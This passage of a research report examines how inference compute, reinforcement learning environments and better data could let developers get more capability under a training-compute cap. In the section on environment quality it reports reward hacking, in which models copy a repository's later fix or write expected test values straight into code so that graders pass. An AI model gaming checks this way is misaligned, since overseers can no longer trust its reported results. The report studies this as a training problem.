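Voting doesn't solve this problem. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time, the wrong answer will get about 20 votes in 100 and the right one about 5. More attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

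An imperfect verifier also limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, with p at 0.05, it accepts about five right answers and one wrong one, so a random choice among them is right about five times in six. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, the choice is right only about a third of the time. Making a thousand attempts would not change these proportions.

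If the judge is bad enough, extra attempts eventually increase the error. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which a judge scores k answers and the procedure favours those with high scores. If the judge always picks the answer closest to the truth, the error falls as 1/k². If the judge's standard is far from the truth, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a wrong one that the judge scores highly. Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when small language models attempted school mathematics problems and a second model judged the answers. In their mathematical model, the advantage of inference compute over training also shrinks as the task gets harder.

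### Trading training compute for inference compute

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gave the first broad estimate of how far inference compute can replace training compute. It used results from language models, programming systems and programs that play board games, and the estimated rate of substitution differed between tasks.

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved |
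|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100× | about 10× |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000× | about 100× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts, such as programming and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000× | 1,000 to 10,000× |

The figures in the last row are the weakest. They rest largely on AlphaCode, a programming system DeepMind presented in 2022. AlphaCode's score kept rising with more attempts when any one of them could count as a success, but levelled off when the system had to choose ten to submit. In that case, 28 times as much inference compute could replace only about ten times as much training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson also had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data. In a similar test on mathematics, the gains levelled off even with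 unlimited attempts. They had low confidence in the largest savings and expected even combinations of methods to save no more than a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

These rates all predate reasoning models, but they are still used. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) relied on those in the second and third rows when they warned that a developer could stay below a legal threshold by moving compute from training to inference.

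### What deployed models show

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines the trade between training and inference compute in recent models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The scores come from GPQA Diamond, a version of the GPQA science test; AIME 2025; Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields; and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination.

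Among models from every half-year examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. On a chart of training compute against tokens, the combinations that give the same score form a rough L. Near the corner, a developer can use less of one by using more of the other, but further out along either arm, adding more of one barely reduces the amount needed of the other.

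To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the larger one. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude), and the analysis does not explain the discrepancy. The training figures are even less precise, because each band of training compute spans a factor of about three, so two models from bands that are nominally ten times apart could be anywhere from 3 to 30 times apart. The increase in inference is therefore better given as a range of 14 to 25 times than as either number alone.

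The trade is probably better when measured in FLOP than in tokens, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 to 25 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 to 8 times as many FLOP.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since they came out on the same day and users can set how long each one reasons. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP to train, which is within the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and that gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much, which is over it. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on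 customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

On harder tests, the larger model generally gained more from each extra token than the smaller one did. This is evidence against Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training compute most effectively on hard, long tasks. If the smaller model gains less from each extra token on a hard task, running it longer is a poor way to catch up with the larger one. The comparison is rough because each rate of improvement comes from only two settings, low and high effort.

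A small model can still match a much newer one by running for longer. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by writing about 43 million tokens. Epoch AI found that in December GPT-5.2, on its low-effort setting, needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score.

Ruiloba Portilla's data have weaknesses. Most of the questions have definite answers, and the training compute for most closed models is an outside estimate. The curves also compare different models, so they may flatten partly because some models write a lot without being very good. Scores already close to 100% may also explain some of the flattening. The study didn't cover repeated attempts, for which the formula above predicts large gains with a reliable verifier.

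### Could a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 one?

Toby Ord argues that inference could undermine rules based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. An earlier version of his paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for such estimates:

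effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each order of magnitude of inference replaces 0.7 orders of training, a 10,000-fold increase in inference, which is four orders, replaces 2.8 orders of training, close to the three that the example needs. This rate is almost exactly Ruiloba Portilla's, since 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.4. At 1.4 orders of inference for each order of training, closing the three-order gap would take 4.2 orders, or about 16,000 times as many tokens. At the rate implied by the quoted token counts, it would take about 3,000 times as many.

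Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about whether the trade can continue that far. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, test scores level off before that point, which suggests that the amount of training compute limits how well a model can score, however many tokens it uses. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau and that getting past one takes substantial research, but he points out that companies are doing this research quickly. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time.

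That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because o3's large advantage over o1-mini came from training as well as from a longer run. Ruiloba Portilla's data do support Ord on one point, that the plateau isn't fixed. On most of the tests, the number of tokens at which the best model scored highest has grown over time.

Ord expects the largest gains on tasks where people can check the answer objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take humans a long time or need methodical reasoning. A user can also use 1,000 times the usual inference compute on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest, whereas training a model with ten times the compute makes the whole project more expensive.

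The total compute this takes depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose a model with 91 billion parameters, trained up to the 10^24 FLOP limit, normally answers a question in 1,000 tokens. With 16,000 times as many tokens, each answer takes about 3×10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed could do that much arithmetic in about three minutes, though generating text would take longer in practice because it uses chips less efficiently. After about 340,000 such answers, running the model would have used more compute than training it.

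Using 100 times as much compute on each task means the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A cap on training compute therefore restrains wide use of abilities that depend on this extra compute more than it restrains someone who needs a few very good answers. Ord notes that this could help a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. He still expects the most capable models to have large amounts of training compute, because they gain from longer runs as well.

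### Agents that work for a long time

A model has little use for millions of tokens on a test made of separate questions. An agent can use them to run experiments, test programs and explore a computer network, so its performance might plateau at a much higher number of tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models with far higher token limits than usual, from 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used context compaction to keep long runs going and let models submit revised answers. Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity and on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. Gains on other tests were weaker. With a large budget, newer models usually solved harder tasks than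 older models did, and solved them more reliably.

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence against an early plateau. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau observed. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent. On a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens and found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with the larger budget. Older models gained less from larger budgets.

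These agents kept improving, but that doesn't mean one long run was the best use of the tokens. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared long runs with independent attempts that start afresh each time. They first worked out how fast independent attempts improve. Suppose one group contains n attempts and another contains m. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds that it comes from the first group are n to m. On the Elo scale, a difference of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400), which gives

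Elo gain = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many independent attempts therefore always add 400 points, whatever the task. (Elo only records which solution is better, so a gain of 400 points can still mean a tiny improvement in quality.)

Liu and colleagues then ran four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended programming and research problems. All four kept finding better solutions. Several of them at first gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could learn from their earlier attempts. By the largest budgets, all four had slowed to less than 400 on average across the problems, so starting afresh would have helped more than continuing. On a shape-packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three separate runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points, which means producing the better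 solution about 82% of the time. Three runs beat ten short ones by even more.

On a programming contest problem, two agents levelled off within their runs of up to three days, while the top ten human contestants kept improving and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people go on learning about a problem in a way that agents do not.

Long histories seem to be part of the problem. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out that an agent spends many tokens rereading its growing record, which can also make it behave worse or stop too soon. If a scaffold restarts an agent from the conversation in which it decided to stop, the agent largely repeats that decision. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (February 2026) found that most agents improved with longer runs up to a point and then stalled or got worse, and that some did worse almost from the start.

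By November the results were more favourable to long runs. *Infrathon* (2026) tested agents on speeding up the software that runs AI systems, and compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones that used the same total GPU time. The long run did better on all six tasks with OpenAI's Astra and on three of the six with Claude. This is a small test on one kind of work, but it suggests that how long an agent should run before starting afresh depends on the model and may increase as models improve.

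Long runs can also be expensive compared with human work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked six models to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. Each run could cost up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. METR estimated that agents were cheaper than people only for budgets below a limit of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 now have stronger successors.

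### The falling price of inference

A run that costs too much today may soon be affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Epoch AI's estimate is about the same. In its FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 cost more per token than o4-mini but used so many fewer tokens that the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a roughly fivefold drop per year.

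Ruiloba Portilla calculated a much faster fall, by a median factor of 73 a year, in the cost of running Artificial Analysis's combined set of tests, but that figure depends heavily on the method. Giving more weight to the more precise trends raises it to 32,000, mainly because o1 was so expensive, and leaving out the performance level that o1 distorts lowers it to 27. The lower range of 5 to 10 is a safer basis for judging a cap.

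Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, other causes must account for a factor of about 3 to 7. Those causes include more efficient software, competition between companies, models that reason more concisely, and smaller models that match older, larger ones.

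A cap on training compute would not stop developers from choosing smaller models. In fact, it would give them another reason to do so. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) works out how to divide a total budget between training and repeated attempts:

total compute = 6ND + 2Nk

Adding parameters to a model increases the compute needed for every attempt it makes at a problem, while adding training data increases only the compute needed for training. A developer who expects to make many attempts is therefore best off training a small model on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 13 billion parameters instead of 91 billion by using about seven times as much data. The smaller model could make seven attempts with the compute that the larger one needs for one.

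Epoch AI expects that models below some size will not work well as general agents, however carefully developers train them. It also suspects that benchmarks make the price decline look larger than it is, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere.

Cheaper tokens have not reduced total spending on inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had been doubling roughly every month. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that some of this kind of growth reflects more ambitious work. An agent uses more compute to complete a week-long project than to answer a question, even if it is no less efficient. Supply is growing as well. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that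 the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold.

If the price of a given result kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a task that needed 16,000 times the usual spending would cost the usual amount after about four to six years. Cheaper tokens don't help, though, once a model has stopped improving with more computation. Models usually need further training to use a larger budget well, much of it reinforcement learning on long tasks.

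## How much can reinforcement learning environments add?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters, so it uses training compute, and a cap that covers post-training limits how much reinforcement learning a developer can do. But the cap does not restrict which tasks the model trains on. A developer who finds tasks that teach the model more per attempt gets a better model from the same compute.

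The gains can be large. After pre-training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek trained it further using only problems with automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and programming. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the extra training used a few per cent of the computing time of pre-training.

### From a task to a score

An RL environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a check that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for an Epoch AI newsletter. Their first example is an environment built from a software repository, which holds a program's code and the history of every change to it. The builder picks a version with a known bug from that history and packages it with an operating system and the tools a programmer would use.

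Suppose the program runs an online shop and charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. The task is a short instruction to fix this bug. The model reads the files, runs the program, edits the code and tries again until it ends the attempt. A grader then runs a set of tests. The attempt scores 1 if the test for two discount codes, which failed before, now passes and all the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise, it scores 0.

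Other environments imitate software that office workers use. In a copy of Excel, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task. A mathematics task needs little more than a question and its answer.

### One training step

Suppose the model tries to fix the discount bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that mean, so the two successes get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six failures get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

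The model never sees a correct solution, and the score doesn't show which of the thousands of tokens in an attempt made the difference. Over many attempts, though, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so training makes them more likely. Steps that make no difference appear about equally often in both, so the adjustments to their probability roughly cancel.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a version of this method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

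advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so dividing by it makes the advantages about +1.73 and −0.58. This division turns out to matter little. GRPO limits how much one step can change the model, and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy. To train R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME result above, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

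If all eight attempts at the discount bug fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the compute used on those attempts.

### What makes an environment useful

Difficulty therefore directly affects how much a model learns per operation. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. If half of a developer's tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the model anything, replacing them roughly doubles the number of informative attempts without extra compute. The replacements also get easier as the model improves, so the developer keeps needing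 new ones.

Variety matters because skills transfer only partly from one kind of work to another. An environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that he sees evidence of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". If so, a developer who wants a model to handle accounts, legal research and laboratory work may need environments for all three.

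Interviewees named resistance to cheating as the most important quality in an environment. A model that fixes the discount bug properly gets an advantage of +0.75, and so does one that finds the later version of the repository and copies the programmers' own fix. Training reinforces both equally. Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models also cheat by finding out what a test checks for and writing the expected values straight into the code. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking, and builders usually need many rounds of revision to close the gaps that allow it.

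No test can settle whether an essay is good, so for such tasks developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times and kept only pairs with a clear winner. When DeepSeek trained against this reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, and relied on fixed rules to score mathematics and code.

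Douglas expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more steps that someone can check. Better ways to judge answers could extend reinforcement learning to more tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A better reward model, like a better set of tests, increases how much a given amount of reinforcement learning can teach.

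### What environments cost

Barber and Denain collected these prices, most of them from their interviews:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI company | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

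Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a September 2025 report. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. That sum is still small compared with the cost of chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

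Running a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute at $2,400 per task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, $15 per million tokens, and five uses of each task. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for good ones. It takes the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would lower the estimate to $600. Even so, a developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task may waste more than that in compute.

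Demand for environments has grown quickly. Rane said in February 2026 that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. In July, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported new funding for one of the many startups that build environments, with people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the investors. Supply has lagged, mainly because quality is hard to maintain. Companies can find experts to write tasks, but then have to check that the experts didn't hand the work to a language model. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about buggy website copies that are useless for training.

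### Environments written by models

Developers also have models write environments. For its 2025 model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had models generate entire environments, including tool descriptions, tasks and scoring rubrics, according to Epoch AI. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds from the technical reports of five Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, that synthetic data forms the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. These developers have not released the datasets or described in detail how they made them.

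*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and produces a working environment with verified multi-step tasks. For some of its data, one language model simulates the software and another simulates the user. The first model reads the tool's documentation, rejects requests with missing or invented details, and otherwise returns a realistic result. Simulating the software avoids the limits and breakdowns of live services.

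*SynthTools* (2025) used language models to create 6,800 environments in 100 fields, with 79,925 tasks that a program can check. At the prices above, buying that many tasks would cost between $16 million and $160 million, though human experts might have written better ones. Training several sizes of the Qwen3 model on records of these tasks made them better at using tools, including some real ones. This is encouraging evidence that the training transfers to real tools, but the models learned by imitating the records, so the result doesn't show how well the environments would work for reinforcement learning.

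### What reinforcement learning has added so far

R1-Zero is the clearest public example, because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. According to Epoch AI, its AIME 2024 score rose from about 10% to 71% over the first 8,000 steps. The higher figures above come from DeepSeek's revised paper and cover the full run. The final score was 86.7% with voting over 16 answers.

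How much compute this took matters a good deal for a cap. Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth of pre-training, based on an early estimate of about 6×10^23 FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens, which it explains in its article on how far reasoning models can scale. DeepSeek's later figures suggest that this estimate is much too high. Even if all 5.3 million attempts had run to the maximum permitted length, they would have produced only about 0.2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports 101,000 hours on H800 chips, worth about $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 3.75% of pre-training.

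The share in FLOP was probably smaller still, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. In its estimates of company spending, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20% of a chip's top speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training. If each chip's top speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have used 2×10^22 to 7×10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.5 to 2% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. That would be under the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty.

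DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 for general use and trained it with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3 starts from the same pre-trained base, so comparing the two gives an idea of what R1's extra post-training added.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad | 43.2% | 78.8% |
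| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The Chinese olympiad took place after DeepSeek had finished collecting its pre-training data, so memorised answers probably do not explain that gain. Software repair improved much less than contest programming, which DeepSeek attributes to a shortage of relevant training tasks. If that is right, training the same base model on more repository environments could have made it better at software engineering.

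OpenAI's models show a similar jump, though the compute figures are less certain. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its highest effort setting scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH test, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. Epoch AI also argues that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing as extra pre-training. This is plausible because, at the rate Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from the Llama models, 10% more training compute adds less than 0.02 to an ability scale on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1 apart. Part of o1's advantage, though, comes from writing longer answers.

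New environments have continued to matter since then. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, entirely to post-training, because the models in each pair share a pre-trained base. Analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) credit major gains in late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning. Neither source separates the effect of better environments from the effect of longer training on them.

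### Where more training stops helping

Khatri and colleagues made the most thorough public study of what happens when a developer keeps training on the same tasks. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems for testing, and found that the share the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

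R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, roughly the value for the paper's best method, the model gets 90% of its gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. After that, more compute on the same problems adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

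Some changes can raise the ceiling itself. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, as did removing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A cap that keeps developers from pre-training larger models would therefore also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

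These curves describe a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues didn't measure what happens when a developer adds new environments, which is the main way to keep improving once the curve flattens. The study is also mostly about mathematics, and it is still unclear how well its results apply to agents that work for hours.

### Is reinforcement learning an expensive way to improve?

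In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that extra compute for reinforcement learning gives poor returns compared with running the model for longer. He compares two charts for o1. On one, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. On the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning slope is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from inference would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

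Later models fit the pattern. Across the training of o1 and o3, AIME scores rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI used ten times as much of this compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. Such large increases were possible because developers started with very little reinforcement learning compute. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large.

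By Ord's ratio, a developer who has to cut reinforcement learning compute to a tenth could make up for it by letting the model write about three times as many tokens. A cap on training compute doesn't count those tokens, which makes it less effective.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord's data are sparse and that the slope depends on the method. The best method in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o3. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, and environments have probably become better and more varied since. Longer attempts may also explain part of the poor return, as R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

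Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, such as many of METR's long software tasks. Ord's ratio can't apply to these tasks, because no amount of extra inference would match the effect of the training. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best understood as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on tasks they could already sometimes do. It still suggests that developers under a cap, who can't increase compute by large factors, would gain more from improving tasks and methods than from making room for slightly longer training.

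### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many.

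For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero, because the model no longer tries the unusual approach that the harder problem requires. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. The study also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

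Other work conflicts with the 2025 study. Khatri and colleagues describe a method called *prolonged reinforcement learning*, or ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and produced strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on a curriculum of tasks can take a model beyond its base model. If these results hold, the limit in the 2025 study may come partly from the tasks and the length of training, which developers can change.

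For long tasks, the distinction matters much less in practice. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10^23, so no realistic number of attempts would help. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. Both models can do each step, but only the more reliable one has a realistic chance of finishing the job. This would explain how the 2025 study could be right about short problems while Epoch AI is right about long ones.

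If the base model firmly limits knowledge and ideas, a cap that holds down pre-training also limits what environments can add. Even then, reinforcement learning could make a model that complies with the cap much better at carrying out long plans.

### How much of this a cap would count

Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. Ord gives a rough figure of 1% of pre-training compute for the first reasoning models, while xAI's chart shows reinforcement learning and pre-training using about equal compute for Grok 4. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from a marketing agency, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training its base model. The article extends this to frontier laboratories in general, but one coding model isn't enough evidence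 for that. A share of around half is plausible for some leading models in 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows, because developers rarely disclose the figures.

Reinforcement learning's share of chip time also overstates its share of FLOP. If a developer divides chip time equally between reinforcement learning and pre-training, and reinforcement learning runs at 10% of the chips' top speed while pre-training runs at 25%, reinforcement learning accounts for only 29% of the operations. A cap in FLOP therefore restricts reinforcement learning less than its share of chip time would suggest.

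The cap does restrict long tasks. Suppose someone downloads DeepSeek-V3 and trains it further under the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Generating and then learning from each token takes about 8 FLOP per parameter in use, or about 3×10^11 FLOP per token. With 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each problem, the limit allows about 2 million mathematics problems, far more than most developers have. With Mechanize's 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, it allows only about 10,600 tasks. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost about $21 million, which a large company could easily afford. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for the best tasks available, since they could use so few.

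Chinese developers already save compute in this way, according to ChinaTalk. American companies sell them roughly $500 million of training data, some of it RL environments. The developers reportedly ask for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, so that they waste fewer attempts on faulty tasks. Exclusive contracts only partly prevent this, because a vendor that can't resell an environment can still build a similar one for the next customer without repeating its mistakes.

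## How much can better data add, including data written by models?

Developers can also save compute in pre-training by choosing better text. In controlled experiments, training on web pages chosen with the best selection methods gave results that would take about 1.5 to 3 times as much compute to match with datasets that were already good, and nearly five times as much with unselected pages. Some of that advantage appears only on the tests the researchers had in mind.

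Text written by models can add more. A small model that learns from a much larger one can become far more capable than you would expect from its own training run, because it benefits from the compute already used to train the larger model.

### Why better data saves compute

Training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore uses 7.8×10^13 FLOP to train on a web page of 1,000 tokens, whether the page is a clear explanation of photosynthesis, a cookie notice or the fortieth copy of a press release. If the model learns nothing from half the tokens in a dataset, replacing them with useful ones roughly doubles what it learns from the same compute.

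Ord argues that developers are short of high-quality text, although he notes that the internet still holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4. He cites court documents showing that Meta trained models on LibGen, a Russian repository of copyrighted books, because Meta couldn't reach GPT-4's level without it.

A cap eases this shortage. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 1.8 trillion tokens, so a developer can discard most of the web.

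### From a web crawl to a training set

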